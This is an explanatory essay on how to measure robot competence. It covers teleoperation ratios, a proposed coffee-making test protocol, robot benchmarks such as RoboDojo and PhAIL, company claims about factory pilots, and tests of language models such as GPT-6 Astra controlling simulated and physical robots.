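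The rules must also cover damage. *CLIFT* describes a policy that let a bottle slip and tip over, then made the inserting motion with an empty hand. In a kitchen, a robot with the same fault might pour boiling water where it expected a mug to be. Testers should therefore judge the outcome rather than how the movements looked, and record what went wrong as well as how often.

### Separating the controller from the hardware

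When a robot drops a mug, the fault may lie with its controller (the policy) or with a hand that can't grip smooth china. Testers can use teleoperation to put a number on the difference:

$$\text{teleoperation ratio} = \frac{\text{robot's success rate on its own}}{\text{success rate with a person operating it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the controller did as well as the person. A low ratio suggests that the machine can do more than its controller achieves with it. If both have low success rates, the problem is probably in the hardware or the remote controls.

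In *Teleopit*, a person operating a humanoid robot put a bottle in a box in 96 of 100 trials. Two policies trained on the successful recordings then did the task alone, one succeeding in 18 of 20 trials and the other in 19 of 20. Dividing their success rates by the operator's gives ratios of 0.94 and 0.99. These results are excellent, but they cover only one task under almost the same conditions as in training, so a ratio near 1 is not by itself evidence of general competence.

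The ratio also depends on the operator and the equipment. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) compared a new teleoperation system with an existing method, force tracking, on the task of fitting a gear into place. The table shows the success rates of novice and experienced operators, and the ratio of a hypothetical policy's 40% success rate to each.

| Operator and control system | Operator's success | Ratio for a policy at 40% |
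|---|---|---|
| Novice, force tracking | 28% | 1.43 |
| Novice, DexTeleop-0 | 44% | 0.91 |
| Experienced, force tracking | 80% | 0.50 |
| Experienced, DexTeleop-0 | 90% | 0.44 |

The same policy could therefore seem better than a person or less than half as good. The operators' rates are rough because each comes from only 25 attempts by novices or 10 by experienced operators. Still, the difference between the two groups is large, and it fits with *Adaptor* (2026), which found that success rose with practice for every teleoperation method tested.

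Studies use operators with very different levels of experience. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) used three people with more than three months' experience, who trained for an hour before the trials. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 real-world tasks on three kinds of robot, used operators with more than 1,500 hours' experience each. They worked under the same task constraints as the policies, which makes the comparison fairer, but they had helped to collect the benchmark's training data, so they probably knew the tasks well. Ratios from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

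### The coffee test as a protocol

To turn Wozniak's idea into a usable test, someone has to settle each of the variables. The numbers below are one reasonable choice.

| Variable | Rule |
|---|---|
| Range of tasks | One task: a mug of hot black coffee, made with whatever the kitchen has, such as a pod machine, a filter machine or a stovetop pot |
| Novelty of setting | 20 homes that the developers have never seen; five trials in each, with the mug and the coffee in a different place each time |
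| Transfer between bodies | The same physical robot throughout; a second robot needs its own 100 trials |
| Practice | No rehearsal in these homes and no software changes during the test; the robot may remember earlier trials in the same kitchen |
| Time | 20 minutes from the front door |
| Human help | None after the request for coffee; a hint, a touch or a remote takeover means failure |
| Reliability | Every trial counts, including any in which the robot fails to start |
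| Damage | Breaking something, flooding the counter or leaving the stove on means failure; an injury or a fire ends the whole test |

An independent tester chooses the homes and records the starting arrangement for each of the 100 trials, so that the teleoperator can attempt the same ones. The number of homes matters more than the number of trials, because a robot that can't work a kitchen's coffee machine will probably fail all five trials there. A hundred trials in a single kitchen would show very little about how the robot would do in unfamiliar ones.

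If the robot is allowed to remember earlier trials, the tester can see whether it learns by reporting the 20 first attempts separately from the 20 fifth attempts. If the robot succeeds on 11 first attempts and 17 fifth attempts, it has probably learned something about each kitchen. The tester could bring the robot back a month later to see whether the learning lasts, and also try it in new homes with the same coffee machines.

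The teleoperator uses the same robot under the same limits on time, help and damage. The operator should be experienced with the equipment but new to the homes. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* included two-minute breaks between sets of trials to keep the equipment from overheating and the operators from tiring, and a test this long would need more breaks.

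Suppose the robot makes coffee in 70 of the 100 trials and the teleoperator in 95. The ratio is:

$$\frac{70/100}{95/100} = \frac{70}{95} \approx 0.74$$

The robot on its own succeeded about three-quarters as often as a person operating the same body. Since the person succeeded 95 times, the hardware was good enough for nearly all of the trials, and the robot's controller probably caused most of its 30 failures.

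### What 0.74 hides

A robot that succeeded in 14 out of 100 trials, when a teleoperator succeeded in 19, would also have a ratio of 0.74, but it would fail too often to be useful in a kitchen. The tester therefore has to publish both success rates along with the ratio.

Even the figure of 70 could describe very different robots. One might succeed in all five trials in 14 homes and in none in the other six, perhaps because it can't use a stovetop pot. Another might succeed three or four times in every home. The first robot has a specific gap that its developers may be able to fix, and its buyers could find out beforehand whether it will work for them. The second is unreliable everywhere. The 30 failures could also consist of 30 cups that were not ready in time or 30 pots left on a lit stove. (With only 20 homes, there is statistical uncertainty as well.)

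The robot and the teleoperator may fail in different trials. For example, both might succeed in 68 trials, only the teleoperator in 27, only the robot in 2, and neither in 3. The robot's success in those 2 trials would prove that the hardware was capable of them, so the hardware's limits could not explain why the teleoperator failed.

One possible reason is that teleoperation makes ordinary tasks harder. The operator may have a narrow view through the cameras, a delay between moving and seeing the result, and no sense of touch. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) reports a study of how much touch feedback helps. Operators moved an egg into a bowl and a fragile potato chip into a tube, with and without the feedback. They stood beside the real robot and watched it directly, but saw the simulation from a fixed view on a monitor. The coffee test also needs a rule about how the operator observes the task, because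 an operator standing in the kitchen can see things the robot's cameras can't, while one in another room may miss something the robot's own sensors detect.

When poor equipment holds the operator back, the ratio makes the controller look better than it is. If better gloves and cameras raised the teleoperator's score from 95 to 99, the ratio would fall from 0.74 to 0.71 even though the robot had not changed. Having someone who has never visited the homes make the coffee by hand would help. If that person succeeded in all 100 trials, the teleoperator's 5 failures would be due to the robot's body and the remote controls together, but the test still wouldn't show how much each contributed.

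Success rates also leave out speed. In the coffee test, a robot that takes 19 minutes gets the same credit as a teleoperator who takes six. For picking up a box, *BEAVR* (2025) lists a human operator's average time beside a score of 10 out of 10, so readers can compare the operator with the policies on both measures.

People who think that the body does part of the thinking may object to dividing the robot's success rate by the teleoperator's. A hand with soft fingertips might make the controller's job easier, as the well-placed microphones did on Ziemke's cricket-like robot, but it would help the teleoperator too. Both success rates would rise, and if the ratio stayed the same, the robot would get no credit for its hand. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare controllers. But if intelligence belongs to the controller and the body together, the robot's 70 successes are a better measure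 of it than the ratio of 0.74.

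## How well do robots do on current tests?

The imaginary coffee robot succeeded about three-quarters as often as a person operating it. Real robot policies do much worse on *RoboDojo*, a benchmark for two-armed robots. As of 3 July 2026, the best of 30 policies completed 8.8% of simulated trials on average, compared with 76.0% for expert teleoperators. On physical robots, the best of ten policies completed 12.8%, compared with 100% for the teleoperators. In November, however, Google reported a 96% success rate for a humanoid robot in car factories. These figures are compatible because the tests differ in their details.

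### Five kinds of difficulty

Many robot benchmarks vary the objects and the wording of the instructions but require much the same movements, so a policy that is good at picking things up can do well on most of the tasks. The 42 simulated tasks in *RoboDojo* cover a wider range of skills, including folding, stacking, inserting and using tools. They fall into five groups, or dimensions, each difficult for a different reason. The table gives the highest success rate any policy reached in each dimension.

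| Dimension | What makes the tasks difficult | Best policy | Teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization (12 tasks) | Backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects change | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision (8) | Small errors ruin the result, as when putting tubes into narrow holes | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon (8) | The job has many steps, as when sorting objects and passing some from one arm to the other | 14.9% | 74.3% |
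| Memory (6) | The robot needs something it saw earlier, such as the order in which another arm put objects in a basket | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open (8) | The instruction is new, although the skills it requires appear in the training data | 1.7% | 79.8% |

The researchers trained the policies on 100 demonstrations of each task outside the open dimension and 100 more of simple picking and placing in varied scenes, about 21 hours of recordings in total. Each policy then attempted every task 50 times, and the researchers trained and tested most policies three times to reduce the effect of luck. The overall success rate gives the five dimensions equal weight. The three teleoperators, who worked in virtual reality, each had more than 1,000 hours' practice in simulation and had helped to build the benchmark's dataset, so their 76.0% reflects expert rather than typical human performance.

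The policy with the best average, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, led in only two dimensions, long-horizon and memory. Even a system that combined the best policy for each dimension would average only 10%, so the low average isn't just a result of policies being good at different things. Thirteen of the 30 policies averaged less than 1%.

The open tasks matter most for judging general competence because they require a robot to reuse what it knows for a new purpose. One is to pick up objects that were not the goal of any training task, though the training data include a lot of grasping. The teleoperators did better on the open tasks than on most of the others, but no policy completed even 2% of them. Policies seem to learn particular jobs much more readily than skills they can apply elsewhere.

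They also have trouble finishing the tasks they start. The benchmark reports both a success rate and a score out of 100 that gives credit for partial progress. On the long-horizon tasks, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 25.7 but finished only 14.9% of trials. Small errors early in a task can accumulate until a later step becomes impossible, and the policies rarely recover.

### Changing the scene

In half the trials of the generalization tasks, the scene looks as it did in training. In the other half, the simulator changes the background, the lighting and the objects the robot handles, and adds up to 25 pieces of clutter. The three policies that scored highest in familiar scenes had nearly the same scores there, but very different scores in the varied scenes.

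| Policy | Score in familiar scenes | Score in varied scenes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 22.0 | 1.6 | 93% |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.3 | 7.0 | 67% |
| π0.5 | 20.9 | 5.8 | 72% |

The policies look about equally good in the first column alone. Spatial Forcing is a version of π0.5 trained to represent the scene in three dimensions, which seems to have helped a little. Most of the other policies lost more than three-quarters of their scores when the scenes varied. People appear to cope far better. Teleoperators succeeded 87.8% of the time overall. If they faced the same mix of scenes, half of them familiar, they must have succeeded in at least 76% of the varied ones, even if they never failed in a familiar one.

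*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a simulation with 1,009 indoor scenes and 413 objects. It tested five policies that had not been trained on the benchmark's tasks. In one task, the robot had to pick up a particular object. When five or more other objects surrounded the target, every policy's success rate was less than half what it was with none nearby.

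Guru and colleagues sorted the failures in a sample of 200 scenes and found that reaching for the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop in performance in crowded scenes. A better hand would not solve this, because a policy that successfully grasps the wrong mug has a problem with seeing or with understanding the instruction.

### Objects out of sight

The eight tasks in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* test abilities that children develop early, such as realising that a toy still exists when something covers it. No policy reached 30% on any of them.

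| Task | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object surrounded by others | 18.0% |
| Pick up an object hidden under others | 14.0% |
| Take an object out of a container such as a drawer | 0% |
| Pack objects that are surrounded by others | 12.1% |
| Pack objects that are hidden under others | 14.2% |
| Pick up an object by the right part | 26.6% |
| Stack blocks in order of size | 0.2% |
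| Lift the mug that hides a ball | 0.3% |

All the tasks are possible with the simulated arm, because the researchers kept only scenes in which a planning program could succeed. But the planner had information that the policies lacked, so its 100% success rate is not a fair target for them. The test also had no human comparison.

The highest figure comes from a task with instructions such as "pick up the hot pan", where the robot has to take the pan by the handle. Policies chose the right part only about half the time, and more specific instructions made little difference. A language model could easily explain why not to grab a hot pan by the rim, but getting that knowledge to affect how a gripper moves is evidently a separate problem.

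The mug task comes from Piaget's work on babies. Two upside-down mugs hang above a surface, with a ball under one of them, then drop and hide the ball. The robot has to lift the mug covering the ball. Guru and colleagues attribute the failures to the policies' inability to use earlier observations. That is probably part of the reason, but lifting a mug at random would succeed half the time. The 0.3% success rate suggests that the policies rarely lifted either mug, in which case the task provides little evidence about whether they could remember where the ball was. The memory tasks in *RoboDojo* are more informative because at least one policy could do some of them. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA completed 12.1%, while none of the other 29 policies exceeded 4.8%.

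All five policies in Guru and colleagues' study learned from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations that rarely include crowded scenes or hidden objects. The policies have different designs but tend to fail in the same ways, so Guru and colleagues suspect the shared data is the cause. If so, more varied demonstrations might help a great deal.

These results show that training on a robot's movements doesn't automatically give a system a baby's understanding of hidden objects. But they aren't a good test of the claim that intelligence develops through a body. A policy that copies demonstrations is more like the kitten in the basket than the one that walked, because it learns from movements it didn't control.

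### Trials on physical robots

The physical half of *RoboDojo* has six tasks for each of three two-armed robots, the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X. Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task and then had ten attempts at each task, or 180 trials in all. Before every trial, the staff laid a picture of the intended arrangement over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Three people then scored a recording of the trial without knowing which policy they were watching.

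The best policy was Physical Intelligence's π0.5. It succeeded 23 times (12.8%), with 13 successes on the Piper, eight on the ARX X5 and two on the Piper X. Each robot had different tasks, so we can't tell how much of this variation is due to the machines. With so few trials, chance could easily move the overall figure a few points either way, but it couldn't explain the gap between π0.5 and the teleoperators, who succeeded every time.

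The average also hides some quite good results. π0.5 stacked bowls in six of its ten attempts, and another policy, InternVLA-A1, did so in seven, although it succeeded in only 7.2% of trials overall. On the same robot, none of the ten policies ever inserted a charger or earned partial credit for trying. A video of π0.5 or InternVLA-A1 stacking bowls might therefore make household robots seem closer to ready than they are.

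These figures are from July, and the leaderboard changes as new policies arrive. The developers of OpenWAM, a policy released in September, claim first place among the physical results, with twice the success rate of π0.5. That would be about 26% if π0.5 still had 12.8%. They trained OpenWAM on roughly 6,400 hours of recordings, some from robots and some from cameras that people wore while doing things. Doubling the success rate within months would be fast progress, but the robot would still fail about three times in four.

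### Counting the seconds

Success rates don't measure speed, and a robot that picks up every item but takes two minutes for each may be useless to a warehouse. Robotics & Automation News (2026) describes the March launch of PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, which uses the measures a factory would, such as units handled per hour and average time between failures.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) explains the method and reports an early test. A single arm with a two-fingered gripper moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. For each item, the tester measures *T*, the time the robot takes to place it successfully. If the robot drops an item and can't recover it, *T* is infinite. These times give *F(t)*, the proportion of items the robot places within *t* seconds. If a robot permanently loses a tenth of the items, *F(t)* never rises above 90%.

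To reduce this to one number, Arkhangelskiy compares the policy with a person operating the same arm:

$$\text{human-relative throughput} = \frac{\text{person's average time per item}}{\text{policy's average time per item}}$$

Both averages cap each item's time at 240 seconds, so an item the robot loses counts as 240 seconds. Suppose a policy places nine items in 20 seconds each and drops the tenth on the floor. Its average is (9 × 20 + 240) / 10 = 42 seconds. If a person takes 6 seconds per item, the policy's throughput is 6/42, or about 14%, of the person's.

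By this measure, the best of four policies in the May 2026 paper was about seven times slower than the person. The robot in the example is also seven times slower, but takes only a little over three times as long when it succeeds. Failures make up part of the difference, so a robot that is "seven times slower" isn't necessarily moving its arm at a seventh of the person's speed.

A single measure can still be misleading. The ACT policy came third in throughput but first when Arkhangelskiy calculated how often each policy would handle an item faster than the person. This can happen if a policy is sometimes very quick and sometimes gets stuck. The best policy depends on whether the buyer cares more about fast successes or about avoiding long delays.

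Comparisons between policies are also uncertain because robot trials are slow, so researchers run few of them. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 recent papers that followed the field's usual practice and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical. None reported how large the error from chance might be. Reliably detecting a five-percentage-point difference from success rates alone would take 600 to 1,500 paired trials for each policy and object. Comparing the full range of times takes far fewer trials, but the top two policies in his test were still too close to separate.

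Which system is better also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a policy places 200 items in an hour and fails with 80, while a teleoperator places 100 and fails with five. The policy would be better if it could simply try again, but probably worse if somebody had to stop the line and fetch a battery from under the machine.

### What companies report

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), it controlled Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robot on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time in what the company calls a pilot. Apptronik's chief executive said the models had improved greatly over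 a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. These are the companies' own claims, without outside verification.

It is unclear whether the 96% refers to brackets or to whole trays. If it refers to brackets, and each tray holds ten, only about two-thirds of the trays would be entirely correct after the robot's first pass. The robot reportedly then went back and fixed any gaps by itself.

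DeepMind also tested the policy on more than 200 laboratory tasks, such as serving food with tongs and tying a ribbon on a gift box. For these tasks, it reported only that success rates were between 30% and 100% higher than before, depending on the task. A robot whose success rate rises from 10% to 20% has improved by 100%, but it still fails 80% of the time.

The previous model's results give a rough baseline. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates with five-fingered hands of 32% for a task with a dustpan, 36% for screwing in a light bulb, 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 92% for unscrewing a bulb. With simpler two-fingered grippers, the rates ranged from 74% to 90%. A doubling would take the dustpan task to 64%. The rate for unscrewing a bulb could not improve by even 30%, since that would exceed 100%, so the reported range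 of improvement can't apply to every earlier task. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity" but gives no scores to show how close the model comes.

DeepMind's staff are more cautious. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, expects the remaining 4% to be hard to eliminate. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. If so, the factory result is good evidence of how well the system can do a job its developers prepared it for, but weak evidence of how general it is.

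Another company, mimic robotics, worked with Black Forest Labs to develop a policy called FLUX-mimic. It starts from a model that has learned to generate video and adds a component that learns to turn the predicted images into movements. The company says that some tasks then need as little as 30 minutes of robot data, compared with 30 hours or more for earlier methods. If this is true, watching recordings can replace much, but not all, of a robot's own practice.

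Some achievements are reported without a success rate. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, including hanging up a dress shirt and opening a door with a key. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he expected them to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. The results show that a robot can do these things, which many people doubted, but not how often it can do them or whether it could open a different door. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, warn that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may prove brittle in use. They judge robots by reliability, speed, cost and adaptability.

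### How 9% and 96% can both be accurate

Results can vary widely with the choice of task alone. On physical robots, the same version of π0.5 has a success rate of 60% at stacking bowls and 0% at inserting chargers. *RoboDojo* averages results over many tasks that its designers chose because they are difficult. The Mercedes-Benz pilot involved one task that a factory wanted done, and nobody would run a pilot on a production line with a task the robot usually got wrong.

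| Result | Tasks | Training | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (best policy in *RoboDojo*'s simulation) | 42, in five dimensions | 100 demonstrations for most tasks, none for the open ones | Some familiar scenes, some altered |
| 96% (Gemini Robotics 2.5) | One, placing brackets in trays | Included a few weeks of additional training | Two factories |

Training matters at least as much. All 30 policies in the simulation had the same modest set of demonstrations to prepare for the tests, so the comparison between them is fair, but their scores don't show how well any of them could do with more. A company preparing for a pilot can keep collecting data on the same brackets and trays until the robot is good enough. That is a sensible way to build a product, but by Chollet's standard, a skill that takes more training data to learn shows less intelligence.

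Novelty probably explains part of the difference too. The brackets lie differently in each bin, but the parts and the job stay the same. Some *RoboDojo* trials, however, use scenes or instructions that were not in the training data. Such changes can have a large effect, as with the policies whose scores fell by two-thirds or more when the simulator changed the scene.

Scoring can have just as large an effect. If a robot performs each step of a job correctly 96% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its success rate is 96% when the tester scores single steps. When the tester scores only complete jobs, the rate for a 59-step job falls to 9%, because the probability of 59 successes in a row is 0.96 to the power of 59, or about 0.09. The two real figures come from different robots doing different things, but this example shows that both percentages could describe the same robot.

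Running the companies' policies on the public benchmarks would be more informative. To get a verified place on the *RoboDojo* leaderboard, developers have to release the trained policy and its code, which a company that earns its money from the policy may not want to do. The policy also has to pass a check on hidden arrangements of objects, which makes it harder to tune a policy to the published ones. A company could instead keep its policy on its own server and connect it to the benchmark remotely, but the result would then be listed separately as unverified. Google has so far given Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to its robotics partners.

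## Can language models control a body they were not trained in?

The policies tested on *RoboDojo* and similar benchmarks learned from recordings of robots at work, and they still fail at most tasks. In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose language models began to outperform some of them, even though developers train these models mainly on text, images and computer tasks. If physical skill comes only from physical experience, a language model should control a robot arm poorly.

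There was already a good reason to expect that. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec made the observation now called Moravec's paradox, that it is fairly easy to get a computer to do things adults find difficult, such as playing draughts well, and very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the newer example of language models, which can solve mathematics problems at the level of an olympiad gold medallist but can't write down the answer with a pencil. Moravec's explanation, like that of Goldfeder and colleagues, was evolutionary: seeing and moving are hundreds of millions of years old, while abstract reasoning is recent. The paradox is about which skills are hard to build, so someone can accept it without thinking that a mind needs a body.

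Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that learning to predict words will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that a house cat understands the physical world better than any language model does. He wants machines to learn world models, largely from video, so he objects more to learning from text than to lacking a body. If he is right, a language model controlling a robot should fail because it doesn't know what will happen when it pushes something. Moravec's paradox suggests a more uneven result, in which the model makes sensible decisions but handles objects clumsily.

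### From planning to moving

Google's SayCan system, from April 2022, used a language model only as a planner. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that SayCan's model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag and going to the spill, and that a placemat would be a poor substitute for a rag. Other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements, which turned out to be the harder part.

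In 2023, Google took a model trained on text and images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output gripper positions. The resulting model, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she was not in its robot data. The model could identify Swift because of what it had learned from internet data, but it had learned how to move the can from the demonstrations.

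*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether general-purpose models can control robots without robot-specific training. In July 2026, Anthropic published a broad set of tests of this question, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave language models from several companies control of simulated robots and a real robot dog, and varied how much of the work the model had to do itself.

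| Method | What the model does | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each force or gripper movement | At best 5.5% success on kitchen tasks with a simulated arm |
| Writing code | Writes a program that runs the robot | Several models kept a simulated robot dog balanced |
| Training a policy | Designs the rewards and trains a network by trial and error | On simple tasks, usually worse than writing code |
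| Supervising a policy | Instructs or corrects a policy that can already move | Simple navigation, and far more success on kitchen tasks |

The models did worst with the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. No model ever got it up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while each model decided what to do. Balancing the robot in real time would have required about 83 commands a second, and the models managed one every few seconds.

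A comparison with MolmoAct, a robot policy, suggests that the language models lacked skill at movement. According to Understanding Robots, MolmoAct succeeded 86% of the time on the kitchen benchmark, where the best language model managed 5.5%. When Berman and colleagues let language models accept or change MolmoAct's proposed movements, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the models changed movements they should have accepted. But on three new tasks the researchers created, which MolmoAct could never do by itself, Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, raised the success rate substantially because it could sometimes tell when MolmoAct's movements were wrong.

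The models had more basic trouble controlling the real robot dog. They had to find an overturned table marked with a blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot. A language model can explain what a reflection is, but Grok didn't apply that knowledge here, much as the robot policies failed to take a hot pan by its handle. No model could steer the dog once round the office corridors using only its camera. Some went past an opening where they should have turned, and others wrongly judged that they had already turned.

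Anthropic reported a better result from another experiment with a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks that people had completed less than a year before. But none of these tasks required low-level control of the robot's movements, and the newest models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

### GPT-6 Astra takes hold of an arm

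OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about two months after Anthropic's report. Within days, people were posting videos of it using a cheap robot arm to slice cucumbers and paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Unlike SayCan, Astra could itself choose the gripper's exact positions.

Robocurve, a start-up that tests robots, measured the improvement on one task, putting a block in a bowl. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that the success rate was 5% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 95% with Astra. An improvement that large is hard to explain if language models know nothing useful about the physical world, though putting a block in a bowl is one of the easiest robot tasks.

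Astra also briefly had the highest average score in *RoboDojo*'s simulation, ahead of policies built for robots. A second article from Understanding Robots found that its performance was very uneven. Astra did extremely well on tasks that needed knowledge or reasoning but only basic handling, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements. The best robot policies were better at precision but worse when the meaning of the instructions varied. If the simulation had included a few more precision tasks, a different system could have ranked first. *RoboDojo* has since separated agents like Astra from robot policies on its simulation leaderboard.

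This is roughly what Moravec's paradox predicts. It also fits the studies in which people and language models rated words, where the models' answers about movement were among the least humanlike.

Even when Astra succeeds, it is slow, because it pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. Its size is probably one reason. Physical Intelligence's π0, an early robot policy, has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and needs 73 milliseconds to produce a second's worth of movement. Understanding Robots cites estimates that a model like Astra has trillions of parameters. In an August test by Robocurve, Claude Opus 5 worked out that it had to remove a sheet of paper before it could put a block in the bowl underneath. It took seven minutes, while a specialised robot model took seven seconds.

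Researchers disagree about whether this will last. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the moving. Zeyu Shen at Princeton doubts that models like Astra will take over. He says they react too slowly to sudden changes and are too big to run on the robot itself, which would leave it helpless if its internet connection failed. These engineering objections are good reasons not to let Astra operate a forklift, but they do not show that a system without a body can't learn to control one.

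### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has tested language models on robots twice. Its first preview, in October 2026, had them control physical robot arms in its laboratory. The second, which it calls AA-Robotics-Sim, came out on 25 November and uses a simulated Unitree G1, the same kind of humanoid that no model could get off the floor in Anthropic's tests. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) explains how the test works:

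1. The model receives a goal, such as "Put the dish from the table into the dishwasher rack". It controls the robot by writing and running code, and sees through a camera in the robot's head.
2. It practises the task in five episodes, each in a new scene.
3. Everything except the files it has written is then deleted. The files may contain notes, programs or descriptions of skills.
4. It attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the files, so the model can't learn from one scored attempt to the next.
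5. Each attempt earns up to 100 points, with partial credit for progress. The final score is the average over ten tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before, came first of nine models with a score of 71.0. Claude Fable 5.2 followed with 57.5, and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1, which suggests rapid progress.

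The results for particular tasks are more informative than the averages.

| Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Reaching the goal without moving a package | All nine models, every time |
| Toy piano | Playing the given melody | Most models in most attempts; GPT-6.2 Astra every time |
| Abacus | Showing the correct sum | GPT-6.2 Astra every time |
| Conveyor | Fitting a part fully onto a cart | GPT-6.2 Astra every time |
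| Dishwasher | Leaving the dish in the rack | Five successes in 90 attempts by all models |
| Laundry | Getting every piece into the drum | No model got a single item in |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at navigation, the piano, the abacus and the conveyor, but in only 21 of 60 at the other six tasks, which include chess, pouring water and carrying a box to a shelf. It did very poorly at laundry. Its score of 71 therefore reflects excellent performance on a few tasks rather than fairly good performance on all of them.

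Much of the difficulty was in grasping. Every time a model got the box onto the shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers, a method that works for a box but wouldn't work for a wet sock. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, still broke it at least once. The conveyor task is a partial exception, since fitting a part fully into place takes some precision.

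The simulated robot's hands may also be at fault. Having a person operate the same robot would help show whether its three-fingered hands can handle a plate or a shirt. Some humanoids apparently can load a dishwasher. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a four-minute demonstration in which a robot made by the company Figure unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. But that robot has cameras in its palms, sensitive fingertips and a control system built for it, and Figure gave no error rate.

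The five practice episodes also gave the models some experience with the body before they were scored in it, and they kept their notes on what they had learned. This is very little practice compared with the 100 demonstrations per task that *RoboDojo* gives its policies. The models may also learn only narrow lessons from such practice. Berman and colleagues asked models to plan a robot dog's whole route through an L-shaped corridor in advance, from a map. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, but on a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials after 20 practice runs.

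### How much the software contributes

Robocurve's bottle test, which Laurente-Ticong reports, shows how much a result can change while the model stays the same. GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms, first with the original control software and then with added tools that let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands without pausing to reason after each one.

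| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model, per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the rise from five to ten, but it is unlikely to explain the fall in time and cost as well. Much of Astra's trouble with standing bottles up came from having to stop after every small movement. Someone who saw only the first column would have concluded that Astra was unreliable at the task.

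Anthropic's researchers found similar effects. Letting the models move a cursor over the camera image to identify objects and find their distance raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. Coloured overlays showing the depth of the whole scene hardly helped. For the robot dog, the most useful aid was a compass reading. The models had evidently been losing track of where things were and which way they were facing, and a small amount of the right information made up for some of that.

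Good software can also do part of the job for the model. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes research in which language models wrote control code for seven handling tasks. The models failed without human-designed components, though methods such as automated debugging and a growing library of reusable functions closed the gap.

The most important component in AA-Robotics-Sim is a separate controller that keeps the humanoid balanced. In July, no language model could make a G1 stand up, but in November every model guided one to its goal without a mistake. Although the November models were better, the controller probably accounts for most of the difference, because it took over the part of walking that the July models couldn't do. The models' perfect navigation scores therefore show that they can decide where the robot should walk and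 direct it there, but not that they could make it walk without the controller.

Balance controllers often learn from bodies. The network that balances Figure's robot learned from more than 1,000 hours of human movement and practised in over 200,000 simulated environments at once. If the G1's controller was trained similarly, the combined system learned partly through a body, even if the language model did not.

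### Where did the skill come from?

If OpenAI and Anthropic trained their latest models on robot data without saying so, these bodies are not really new to the models. Anthropic denied making any special effort with its earlier models, saying the improvements "have emerged from much more general scaling" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*). Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so this is the company's own account, and it predates the autumn models.

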